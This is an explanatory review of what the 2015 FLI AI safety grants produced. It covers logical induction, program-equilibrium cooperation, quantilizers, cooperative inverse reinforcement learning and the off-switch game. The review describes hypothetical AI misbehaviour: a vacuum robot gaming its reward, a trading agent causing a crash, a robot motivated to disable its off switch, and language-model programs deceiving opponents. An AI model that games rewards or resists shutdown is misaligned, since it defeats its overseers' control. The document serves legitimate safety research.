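# What the research projects funded by the Future of Life Institute in 2015 produced

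## The 37 projects and how their results can be judged

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a Boston nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. Its 2015 AI Safety Grant Program paid researchers, most of them at universities, to study how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) safe and beneficial. In January 2015, many leading AI researchers had signed an open letter asking for such work, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had pledged $10 million in response. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the program was the first formal competition to offer mainstream academics money for the subject.

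On July 1, 2015, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), named 37 winning teams from almost 300 applicants in *And the winners are…* (2015). Grants ranged from $20,000 to $1.5 million and could last up to three years. Musk's share was capped at $6 million, and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker then attached to the charity evaluator GiveWell, added $1,186,000, so a little under $7.2 million was available. Sources differ on the total awarded. FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives $7.1 million, but the amounts in its table add up to $6,704,830. The current program page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. FLI paid the grants in yearly instalments and told applicants in *An International Request for Proposals* that reviewers would probably cut some grants at renewal, drop others and perhaps raise a few. The lowest figure may therefore be what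 FLI finally paid, though the page doesn't confirm this.

In 2015, each AI system did one job, such as recognising speech, labelling photographs, translating text passably or learning to play Atari games, and no model could write software on request. The teams therefore worked on image classifiers, mobile robots and trading programs, or, if they were concerned about machines smarter than people, on mathematical models of such machines. GiveWell noted that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. Nearly all leading systems now rely on deep learning, so much of the teams' work could remain useful only if it also applied to a different kind of system.

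The grants are grouped below by the main method in each proposal. Amounts are in thousands of dollars, as FLI listed them in 2015.

| Type of study | Lead researcher, institution (amount) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Stuart Russell, UC Berkeley (343); Francesca Rossi, Padova (275); Benja Fallenstein, Machine Intelligence Research Institute (250); David Parkes, Harvard (200); Paul Christiano, UC Berkeley (50); Bart Selman, Cornell (25) | 1,143 |
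| Formal proof | André Platzer, Carnegie Mellon (200); Alex Aiken, Stanford (101); Ramana Kumar, Cambridge (37) | 338 |
| Experiments with learning systems and robots | Percy Liang, Stanford (255); Stefano Ermon, Stanford (250); Owain Evans, Oxford (227); Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State (200); Manuela Veloso, Carnegie Mellon (200); Daniel Weld, Washington (200); Bas Steunebrink, IDSIA (197); Brian Ziebart, Illinois at Chicago (134); Fuxin Li, Georgia Tech (122); Long Ouyang, Theiss Research (100); Benjamin Rubinstein, Melbourne (99); Kaj Sotala, Theiss Research (20) | 2,003 |
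| Surveys and forecasting | Vincent Conitzer, Duke (200); Katja Grace, Machine Intelligence Research Institute (49) | 249 |
| Simulations and quantitative models | Michael Wellman, Michigan (200); Owen Cotton-Barratt, Centre for Effective Altruism (120); Seth Baum, Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs (100); Seth Herd, Colorado (98); Michael Webb, Stanford (76); Adrian Weller, Cambridge (50) | 644 |
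| Policy analysis | Nick Bostrom, Oxford (1,500); Heather Roff, Denver (137); Michael Wooldridge, Oxford (125); Peter Asaro, The New School (117) | 1,879 |
| Training and workshops | Wendell Wallach, Yale (180); Anna Salamon, Center for Applied Rationality (112); Jacob Steinhardt, Stanford (88); Moshe Vardi, Rice (69) | 449 |

The boundaries are rough, since Russell's team planned experiments as well as theory, and Roff's planned a public dataset of weapons alongside its policy work. Bostrom's center received 22% of the money. The median grant was $125,000, which pays for part of one researcher's time over two or three years, so most of these projects should not be expected to produce as much as a laboratory would. GiveWell reports that FLI had told finalists that requests under $100,000 stood a better chance.

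### The ideas the projects share

An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. A robot vacuum cleaner is a simple agent that senses walls and dirt and chooses where to drive next. Its designer can write the goal as a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, which the agent tries to make large. Suppose the designer gives the robot one point per gram of dirt collected. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), the published version of the document on which FLI based the competition, points out that if the robot can also empty its own container, it will score highest by endlessly dumping the dirt on the floor and collecting it again. The designer should have rewarded a clean floor instead of the amount of dirt collected.

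Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want it to. The vacuum cleaner fails at this even though its motors and code have no faults, and a better planner would only help it find the dumping trick sooner. Several teams therefore treated alignment as a separate problem from capability.

Outcomes are usually uncertain, so an agent needs a way to compare actions. The standard method is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose the chance of rain is 30%, getting soaked is worth −10, and carrying an umbrella is worth −1 whatever the weather. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.3 × (−10) = −3, while taking it has an expected utility of −1, so the agent should take it. The calculation covers only the outcomes that somebody thought to list. To address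 that gap, Dietterich's team proposed systems that first rule out unsafe actions, allowing for their own ignorance, and only then maximise utility, according to the project summaries that accompany the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a program observes behaviour and infers the reward function behind it, reversing the usual process of computing behaviour from a reward function. If a driver goes home the long way every evening, a program that assumes she plans perfectly will conclude that she enjoys the longer road, when she may never have heard of the shortcut. Evans's project was about this mistake. Russell's proposal makes the same point with cancer, which people have not yet cured. A machine should not infer from this that they don't mind the disease.

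Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it meets in use. Someone who learned to drive on dry summer roads and brakes the same way on ice faces a similar problem, but can at least feel the car slide. In their proposals, Liang wrote that most learning systems cannot detect when an input lies outside what they were built for, and Ziebart wrote that statistical models often become more confident on unfamiliar inputs, where a person would become less confident. A system facing distribution shift should either keep performing well or notice the problem and stop or ask for help. The grants supported work on both approaches.

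Formal verification means proving, with a computer checking each step, that a program or design has a stated property. Engineers could watch a traffic-light controller for a month without seeing green in both directions at once, but a proof would cover every possible sequence of signals, including those that didn't occur that month. By 2015 this was already practical for some serious software. Russell and colleagues cite seL4, an operating system core whose code researchers had checked mathematically against a formal description of what it should do.

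### What each kind of study can establish

A verification theorem about an agent has a fixed form, which Russell and colleagues write as: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Even if the theorem is true, the agent can be dangerous because φ is false or because ψ is the wrong requirement. In the traffic-light case, φ includes the assumption that the lamps show what the controller orders, so the proof no longer applies to a crossing where a red lamp has burnt out. If the requirement ψ is "never two greens", a controller can satisfy it by showing red in all directions forever. Having a computer check the proof removes doubt that ψ follows from φ, but it doesn't show that φ is true or that ψ is the right requirement. Nobody can prove that ψ is right, because "beneficial" has no separate formal definition to prove it against.

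A typical theorem about learning guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned rule has an error rate of at most ε, where δ and ε are small numbers the theorist picks. Such theorems usually also assume that examples in training and in use are independent draws from the same source, an assumption that distribution shift violates. Even where the assumption holds, Russell and colleagues add, a meaningful guarantee can require a prohibitive number of examples.

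Experiments avoid the problem of unrealistic assumptions, but their results apply more narrowly. A benchmark result (a score on a fixed test) holds for the models and data that the researchers tested. If a method caught strange inputs to an image classifier in 2016, that is a reason to try it on a language model in 2026, but not yet evidence that it works there.

A survey shows how a particular group of people answered questions worded in a particular way. Forecasts collected from AI researchers measure what those researchers believe, and only events can show whether they were right. Moral surveys have a different problem, because agreement with the public can be measured but doesn't show that a judgement is right. Conitzer's team wanted to use human moral judgements to build a system that makes plausible ones, but wrote in its proposal that human moral judgements often have serious flaws.

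Simulations and risk models work out the consequences of rules that the modeller wrote. Wellman's group planned to search artificial markets for weaknesses that trading programs could exploit. Such a search can reveal a way for markets to crash that nobody had considered, but not how often real markets crash that way. Baum's project proposed fault trees, diagrams that break a disaster down into the smaller failures that must combine to cause it. The calculated probability of the disaster is only as good as the probabilities entered for the smaller failures, and for a machine far smarter than people, there is no accident record on which to base them.

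Policy analysis can clarify a definition or reveal a gap in the law, but its effect then depends on whether legislators and diplomats use it. Datasets are easier to verify because anyone can count the entries again. Attendance is almost the only thing about a workshop that is easy to establish.

### Three tests of influence

It is hard to judge whether anybody needed a study from what it can establish in principle. It helps to ask whether the result is an output of the grant, whether later work used it, and whether it is still in use in 2025 and 2026.

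A grant output is a paper, program, dataset or event that FLI lists under a 2015 grant, or whose own funding note names that grant. The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) prints the recipient's name beside nearly every paper, which makes the listed papers easy to match to grants. Funding notes are also needed because FLI's lists stop around the end of 2016, while the longest grants could run until 2018. The publication list has nothing by Roff, for instance. FLI's index of programs, *Grant programs*, now lists only 34 grants for 2015, apparently because the program page no longer has entries for Platzer, Roff and Rossi.

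Passing this test shows only that a link is documented. FLI's list of results includes *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, a Reykjavik University technical report dated 2013, two years before the grants. Some work also had more than one funder. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) thanked FLI for $49,310 and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for $8,700, and no one can say which funder paid for which idea. FLI's rules barred applicants from relabelling research they were already doing, but Open Philanthropy, looking back in 2017, had become more worried about such proposals.

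Citation counts are poor evidence that later researchers used a result. Authors also cite papers to be polite, to fill out a paragraph of related work, or to disagree. A paper can cite Russell's group for the remark that alignment matters, then train a model by a method that takes nothing from the group's work. A better test is whether the later work would stand without the earlier result. It would not if the later researchers proved a theorem from the earlier definition, ran the earlier code or repeated the earlier survey questions. Such use counts for more when it comes from people outside the original team, who had no stake in the idea's success.

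Press coverage is even weaker evidence of a project's results. The Future of Life Institute credited a paper by Stuart Armstrong and Laurent Orseau, on agents that people can safely interrupt, with helping to bring concerns about control into the mainstream, and pointed to articles in Business Insider and Forbes. Those articles show that readers heard about the problem, but they don't show whether any engineer built an interruptible agent.

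Present use is the hardest test to pass, because the field has moved from single-purpose programs to general models that write, code and act. Good evidence would be software that someone still maintains, a definition that new papers use, or a survey that researchers keep repeating. When a result is no longer used, the reason matters. Some ideas failed, some answered questions that people stopped asking, and some were replaced by work built directly on them, which is a kind of success. The test also undervalues results that led other researchers to avoid a dead end, because nobody can count the projects they never started.

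## Theorems about how a limited reasoner should think: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies how to align machines much smarter than people. FLI awarded it $250,000 for a project led by Benya Fallenstein, whom FLI lists as Benja. *AI Researcher Benja Fallenstein* (Revathi Kumar, 2016) reprints the team's promise to improve its small models of corrigible agents, which let people correct them or switch them off. The team also promised to study how agents can cooperate, and to look for a theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, since the usual models put the agent outside its environment. It hoped to start work on finding a goal inside a world model that uses different concepts, such as a goal about diamonds in a model that contains only quantum fields.

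MIRI calls this kind of work agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal but limited agent should reason and decide. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, used the history of computer chess to defend it. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of possible moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but Shannon's description defined what programmers' shortcuts should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar definition for reasoning in general before anyone built a machine that reasons better than people do.

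Kumar lists six papers under the grant, none of them mainly about corrigibility. The team counted one of them, on logical induction, among the two or three largest results it had achieved.

### Being unsure about mathematics

Anyone with a computer can check whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. A person without one should probably put the chance at about 10%, but standard probability theory rules out that answer. Under the theory, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because a true statement follows from anything. A perfect reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The theory can handle ignorance about the world, such as how a coin landed, but it assumes that the reasoner has already worked out every consequence of what it knows.

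*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), whose funding note names the FLI grant, replaced that assumption with a market. Each mathematical sentence becomes a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner posts a price for every sentence and must buy or sell at that price, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover publishes its results. By day n, for example, it might have listed every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

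The traders in this market are programs. Each day a trader places buy and sell orders that may depend on the prices so far. A trader counts as efficient if its computing time on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and the prover lists it on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day is down at most $5 by then. From that day on, all its shares are worth $1 each, and it gains another 50 cents every day without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues say that such a trader exploits the market. To define this exactly, they calculate the value of a trader's holdings on each day in every "world". A world is an assignment of true and false to sentences that doesn't contradict the theorems listed so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and all such worlds, have a lower bound but no upper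 bound. The lower bound means that the trader risks only a finite amount.

A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of logical induction, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list twelve properties that philosophers and computer scientists have wanted in a limited reasoner. They designed their method to have only two of these, that a computer can run it and that no efficient trader can exploit it, and the other ten follow from those two.

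A trader can profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the prover shows that at least one of two sentences is true, though neither can ever be proved alone. A trader that buys ten shares of each, at 20 and 30 cents a share, pays $5 for holdings worth at least $10. If the market keeps offering those prices, the trader can repeat the purchase forever.

### The price of a digit

If the market prices "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 15 cents on each day n, a trader can profit by selling one share a day. About one digit in ten is a 7, so the trader takes in 15 cents a day and pays out about 10 cents on average. After 1,000 days it is about $50 ahead, and it can keep profiting this way. If the price stayed at 6 cents, a trader that bought one share a day would gain about 4 cents a day. The price has to approach 10 cents, because at any other level some trader could profit forever.

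The actual theorem differs from this story in two ways. First, it uses the digit of pi in position Ack(n, n) instead of the nth digit. A program can compute the nth digit in polynomial time, so an efficient trader could work it out, and the price would move towards 0 or $1. Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody could write out Ack(4, 4) in full. Second, the trader in the proof never has more than one share's worth of bets open at a time. A trader that sold every day would build up unsettled bets while it waited for the prover, and its possible losses would be unlimited because those bets could all go against it.

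The theorem also assumes that the digits are hard to predict, meaning that no efficient strategy, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out positions where 7s are more or less common than one in ten.

### How to build the market

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor exists by constructing one from three procedures. Its existence isn't obvious, since any list of prices seems beatable by some trader.

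The first, MarketMaker, takes a single trader and finds prices at which that trader can't profit. The proof that such prices exist uses a rule that raises the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, without going below $0 or above $1. Because a trader's orders must, by definition, change continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, and neither trade can make money. A program can find such prices only approximately, by trying one list of fractions after another, so MarketMaker lets the trader gain up to 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, which adds up to no more than $1 over all days.

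Budgeter, the second procedure, scales a trader's orders down so that it can never lose more than b dollars.

TradingFirm merges all efficient traders into one. A computer can list these traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. The firm gives trader number k, held to a budget of b dollars, the weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, and on day n it uses only the first n traders. With these weights, the largest possible losses of all the traders at all budgets add up to $2. If one trader could win without limit, the firm would too, since the others couldn't lose enough to cancel the winnings.

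Each day the full algorithm runs MarketMaker against TradingFirm. The firm never gains more than $1 in total, so no trader inside it makes unlimited profits, and the resulting prices form a logical inductor.

Continuity also prevents traders from making a guaranteed profit on a sentence that refers to its own price, such as "my price today is below 50 cents". If traders could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at 50 or above, they would profit whatever the price was. But a trader whose orders vary continuously with the price, and who buys at 49 cents and sells at 51, must do nothing at some price in between. If the sentence says 80 cents instead, the market's price converges to 80 cents, staying so close that no efficient trader can tell which side it will land on.

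### What follows, and what doesn't

Most of the proofs describe a trader that would get rich if the property failed. For example, if the price of a sentence kept swinging, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must settle. The settled prices obey the laws of probability. Sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute settle at a price strictly between $0 and $1.

Perhaps the most useful property is that the prices can become accurate before proofs are found. Suppose a program only outputs numbers in a certain range. The statement "the output on input n is in the range" is true for every n, though checking it may take far longer than n days. If an efficient program can write out such a series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are.

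The property MIRI cared about for alignment is self-trust. Roughly, a logical inductor now assigns a sentence a probability of at least 95%, conditional on its later assigning that sentence more than 95%. A machine that plans ahead needs some reason to rely on conclusions it hasn't reached yet, and earlier attempts to supply one in formal models ran into paradoxes.

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm has "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds". The guarantees hold only in the long run, and no computable formula can give the length of that run. If one could, a computer could use it to decide whether any given sentence has a proof, which is known to be impossible. The algorithm also doesn't make decisions. Users can't direct it to concentrate on one conjecture, and the researchers have no guarantee that it gives sensible answers about what would follow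 if a known theorem were false. An agent that compares its options may need such answers, because all but one of those options are actions its own program will not take.

In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer published a theory of bounded inductive rationality that addresses decisions, which the earlier work had left out. Their agent faces a long series of choices and has many efficiently computable hypotheses about which choices will be rewarded. It must test each hypothesis infinitely often and act on those whose predicted rewards arrive. The theory applies the idea behind logical induction to actions instead of beliefs. Demski worked at MIRI and Conitzer led another of the 2015 grants, so the theory is follow-on work by people close to the program.

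### Agents that predict each other

Games raise a similar problem of self-reference. A Bayesian player starts with a list of strategies its opponent might be using, gives each a probability, and updates those probabilities as it watches the opponent play. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if each player gives the other's true strategy some positive probability, a "grain of truth", then in a repeated game they end up close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing strategy alone. It is hard to find a list that contains the players' own best strategies, because the best response to a list is usually more complex than anything on it. Two players therefore usually can't have each other's strategies on their lists, since each would have to be more complex than the other.

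Before 2016, only small lists of strategies were known to work. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The list contains every strategy of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever". If tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added, the best response is no longer on the list.

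Their solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?" The program may itself query the oracle. It could therefore check which output it is more likely to produce and then produce the other, which would make any definite answer wrong. The oracle avoids this contradiction by tossing a fair coin to choose its answer. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and neither answer is wrong. The oracle may randomise only when p is exactly the true probability or when the program may never finish.

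With such an oracle, a best response to the class of oracle-using programs is itself an oracle-using program. The class also contains every ordinary computable strategy. The oracle isn't computable, but a program can make a series of guesses that converge on it, though nobody can tell when the guesses have come within a given distance.

A grain of truth is not enough for players to reach an equilibrium when they don't know the rules. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian players in a game of matching pennies, where one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. One repeatedly plays heads, heads, tails, while the other always plays heads. Both could do better, but each began nearly certain that any departure from its routine would bring zero reward forever, so neither ever experiments. Thompson sampling solves this problem by having a player pick one hypothesis at random,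 according to its current probability, and act for a while as if it were true. Players that do this explore enough to approach an equilibrium in any computable game, known or unknown.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) builds its own class of strategies from reflective oracles and again uses Thompson sampling where the game is unknown. It also constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future behaviour, to answer a question other researchers posed in 2023. Both results depend on reflective oracles, so this line of work was still in use ten years after the grant, though only within pure theory.

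### Programs that read each other's code

In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who both cooperate get 2 points each, and two who both defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player therefore scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which the players are programs that can read each other's source code. If a program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, its opponent scores most by being a copy. But if one copy has an extra comment in its code, the two programs defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does.

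Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, analysed a less fragile program called FairBot. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to k characters long, that its opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other if k is large enough. This is surprising because each seems to wait for the other, which should make both searches fail and both programs defect. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen consider the question got it wrong at first.

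For a large enough k, both FairBots cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result about logical systems that can express statements about their own proofs. It states that if such a system can prove "if p is provable, then p is true", then it can prove p. Let p be "both FairBots cooperate". If a short enough proof of p existed, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, so p would be true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove p, and the FairBots find the proof.

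The original theorem sets no limit on the length of proofs, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. Critch proved a version with limits and used it to show that two programs will cooperate with each other if each is written to cooperate when it finds a proof that the other will, and both search far enough. This holds even if their code is completely different. Kumar reports that the team considers this the first proof of robust cooperation between actual programs, since earlier versions needed imaginary machines with unlimited computing power.

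In 2025 Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner had language models play games of this type. The models wrote programs that could read their opponents' programs, and some of those programs cooperated while others deceived. The experiment shows that real AI systems can now play such games, but not that anyone needed Critch's theorem, because the setting goes back to Tennenholtz and a program can judge its opponent's code without proving anything about it. FairBot would also be hard to use against an opponent that is itself a neural network, since it would need a proof about the behavior of a system with millions or billions of learned numbers.

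### Choosing at random from the better options

Jessica Taylor's contribution is the easiest to apply. MIRI's announcement of it, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a machine that is told to make money on the stock market and would do so even if that caused a crash. It has the same fault as the vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt to collect it again.

Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a distribution of actions that people already trust, such as the actions a human trader might take. It ranks them by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to the original probabilities. In the notation of *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), P(x) is an outcome's trusted probability, and the quantilizer gives that outcome at most P(x)/q. If c(x) is the harm an outcome does, and is never negative, then

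expected harm = Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ P(x)c(x),

where Q is the quantilizer's distribution. Its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. With q = 0.01, a disaster that has one chance in a million under the trusted distribution has at most one in ten thousand under the quantilizer. Nobody needs to know in advance what the disaster is.

The guarantee depends on the numbers put into it. If 1% of the trusted actions are harmful and they score best, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may choose a harmful one every time. Small risks also add up. A one-in-10,000 risk of disaster per choice gives a 63% chance of at least one disaster over 10,000 independent choices. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in agent foundations, is favorable toward the idea of a safe class of actions that doesn't require trust in any single one, but raises the question of where the trusted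 distribution would come from.

Later researchers used the idea. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applied quantilizing agents to cases where the reward signal is wrong, and it acknowledges Taylor's comments. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) cites the quantilizer, though a citation is weaker evidence of use.

Engineers often use a similar method, in which a language model writes n answers and they keep the one that scores highest. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the n, so its probability of being chosen is at most n times its probability of being written in a single attempt. Choosing the best of 100 answers therefore gives the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. But the method is simple enough that people could invent it without Taylor's paper.

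The most direct assessment of optimising less strongly in frontier systems is in Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which cites Taylor for the general idea. DeepMind expects a significant loss of performance, because the restriction weakens the system's planning everywhere, and doubts that the safeguard will be worth that loss. It is more favourable to limiting how far ahead training rewards a system for planning, which needn't make the system worse at short tasks.

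### Does any of this apply to neural networks?

Soares and Fallenstein argue that theory is needed because testing isn't enough. They cite a 2002 experiment in which a search program, asked to design an oscillator, used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the parts the designers thought relevant would never have produced that solution. If a much smarter system can surprise people in the same way, they argue, its designers must understand why it should work as well as test it.

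Garrabrant and colleagues add that theory can guide practical shortcuts. Their example is the variational autoencoder, a neural network whose training method comes from Bayesian inference, which is too slow to carry out exactly. They hoped that logical induction could likewise guide shortcuts for systems that reason about programs or about themselves.

These doubts date back to the time of the grant. In an online question session, MIRI (2016) acknowledged that Open Philanthropy's research advisers didn't think its work on logical uncertainty or decision theory was likely to matter for safety. Reviewers had also found the preliminary results that led to logical induction unimpressive, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the finished paper was important. Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, traced part of the dispute to a disagreement with Paul Christiano, another 2015 grantee,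 about how hard it will be to align a system without a principled theory of how it reasons abstractly.

That is still the main question, and the way AI developed has favoured the doubters. Shannon's tree was useful because programmers built chess programs that searched it. Nobody builds a language model out of traders and a market maker, so the theorems don't apply to one unless someone shows that training makes it behave approximately like a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues proposed, as future work, a modest first experiment in which fast traders in one narrow subject would set prices by gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. The success of language models doesn't refute Soares and Fallenstein, though, because they claimed that people would need the theory to trust capable systems, not to build them, and methods for aligning and monitoring such systems are still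 imperfect.

By October 2016 MIRI was dividing its research time between the 2014 plan and a new agenda on machine learning that Taylor led. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. By then MIRI had come to think alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards machines smarter than people. Later that year the agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, left to continue as independent researchers.

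## Models of agents that let people correct them

MIRI had promised better models of corrigible agents, but the grant program's main results on the subject came from Stuart Russell's group at the University of California, Berkeley. FLI awarded Russell $342,727. The project's aims included a mathematical framework for alignment and an account of how limited computing power, in people and machines, affects alignment (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*). Russell compares the problem to the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that. He thinks a robot should treat a request only as evidence of what a person wants, and weigh it with everything else it sees the person do.

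### A game in which only one player knows the goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two problems with having a robot use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer a person's reward function and then act on it. First, a robot that sees its owner reach for coffee every morning and adopts her reward function will want coffee itself, when it should want her to have some. Second, IRL assumes that she acts as efficiently as she would alone. This teaches the robot poorly because, for example, she never shows it where she keeps the spare coffee.

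Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a game played by a human and a robot. How much the human values each outcome is determined by θ, which may be one number or many. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. At each step both players see the state of the world, choose their actions and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. Learning more about θ helps the robot earn more reward, so nobody has to program it to learn, and the human gains from teaching it for the same reason.

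A 2014 model by Alan Fern and colleagues, in which a digital assistant infers a user's goal, was a forerunner of this idea. That model treated the user as part of the environment, whereas CIRL treats her as a player who can adapt to the robot. Researchers now usually call games like CIRL assistance games.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a CIRL game always has a best pair of strategies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, meaning the probabilities it currently assigns to θ. Games in which each player has private information are extremely hard to solve because each player has to reason about what the other has seen, so the best action can depend on everything that has happened so far. In CIRL only θ is private, and both players see every move. Apart from its effect on the current state, the past therefore matters to the robot only through what it revealed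 about θ.

The proof replaces the two players with an imaginary coordinator, who sees what both players can see and gives the human a rule such as "if θ is this, do that". This turns the game into a problem for a single decision-maker, in which the hidden part is a combination of the world state and θ. This problem can still be very hard, but it is exponentially easier than the general two-player problem.

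### Paperclips and staples

In the paper's example, the human and the robot each move once. The human makes two items, which can be two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The robot starts by treating every value of θ as equally likely. Because it learns nothing more after her move, its best choice is the option that would be worth most to her if θ equaled its average estimate at that point.

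Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she acts as though she were alone, she makes two paperclips. A robot that expects people to act this way can conclude only that θ is above 0.5. Its average estimate of θ is then 0.75, so it values 90 paperclips at 67.5 and a mixed batch at 50. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that θ is exactly 0.5, because only a person with no preference would make that choice if she were alone.

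| She makes | Worth to her | Robot's estimate of θ | Robot makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 1.04 | 0.75 | 90 paperclips | 46.80 | 47.84 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.20 on the robot's. The signal leaves the robot with a slightly wrong estimate, but the robot still takes the best available action.

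Someone who prefers paperclips should still make one of each if 92θ, the total value of two paperclips and 90 more, is less than 51. This is true when θ is below 51/92, or about 0.554. By symmetry, someone who prefers staples should make one of each if θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. If the robot knows that everyone in that range makes one of each, its average estimate of θ on seeing that choice is still 0.5, so it still makes 50 of each and neither player has a reason to change. Acting as an expert would alone is therefore not always the best way to teach the robot, even when the robot expects the person to act that way.

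Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated grid world, with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. A simulated human steered the robot for the first half of each run, and the robot then continued alone from a random position. In their illustration, the expert went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. The teacher visited both rewarding areas. Robots with teachers did better on every measure. Teaching worked best when the robot expected a moderately reliable human. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing, and one that expected perfection couldn't distinguish between the many reward functions that predicted the same path.

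The theorem about best strategies assumes that the human and the robot can agree on their strategies before the game begins. The researchers acknowledge that this is not feasible in practice, because nobody can program the human.

### The off-switch game

A robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch even if nobody gave it a survival instinct because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used CIRL to work out when a robot would leave its off switch enabled.

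The robot moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. Only she knows what the action is worth. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to her and 0.4 to it being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a human who never errs will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

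Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with such a human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because free information can't make a decision-maker worse off on average. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or harmful, even if it is nearly certain which.

Uncertainty about rewards usually makes no difference to an agent, because it can plan with the average reward. It matters here because the robot learns something about the reward from the human's choice. If the outcome depended on lightning instead, and the action went ahead 60% of the time whether it was good or bad, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the robot should act at once.

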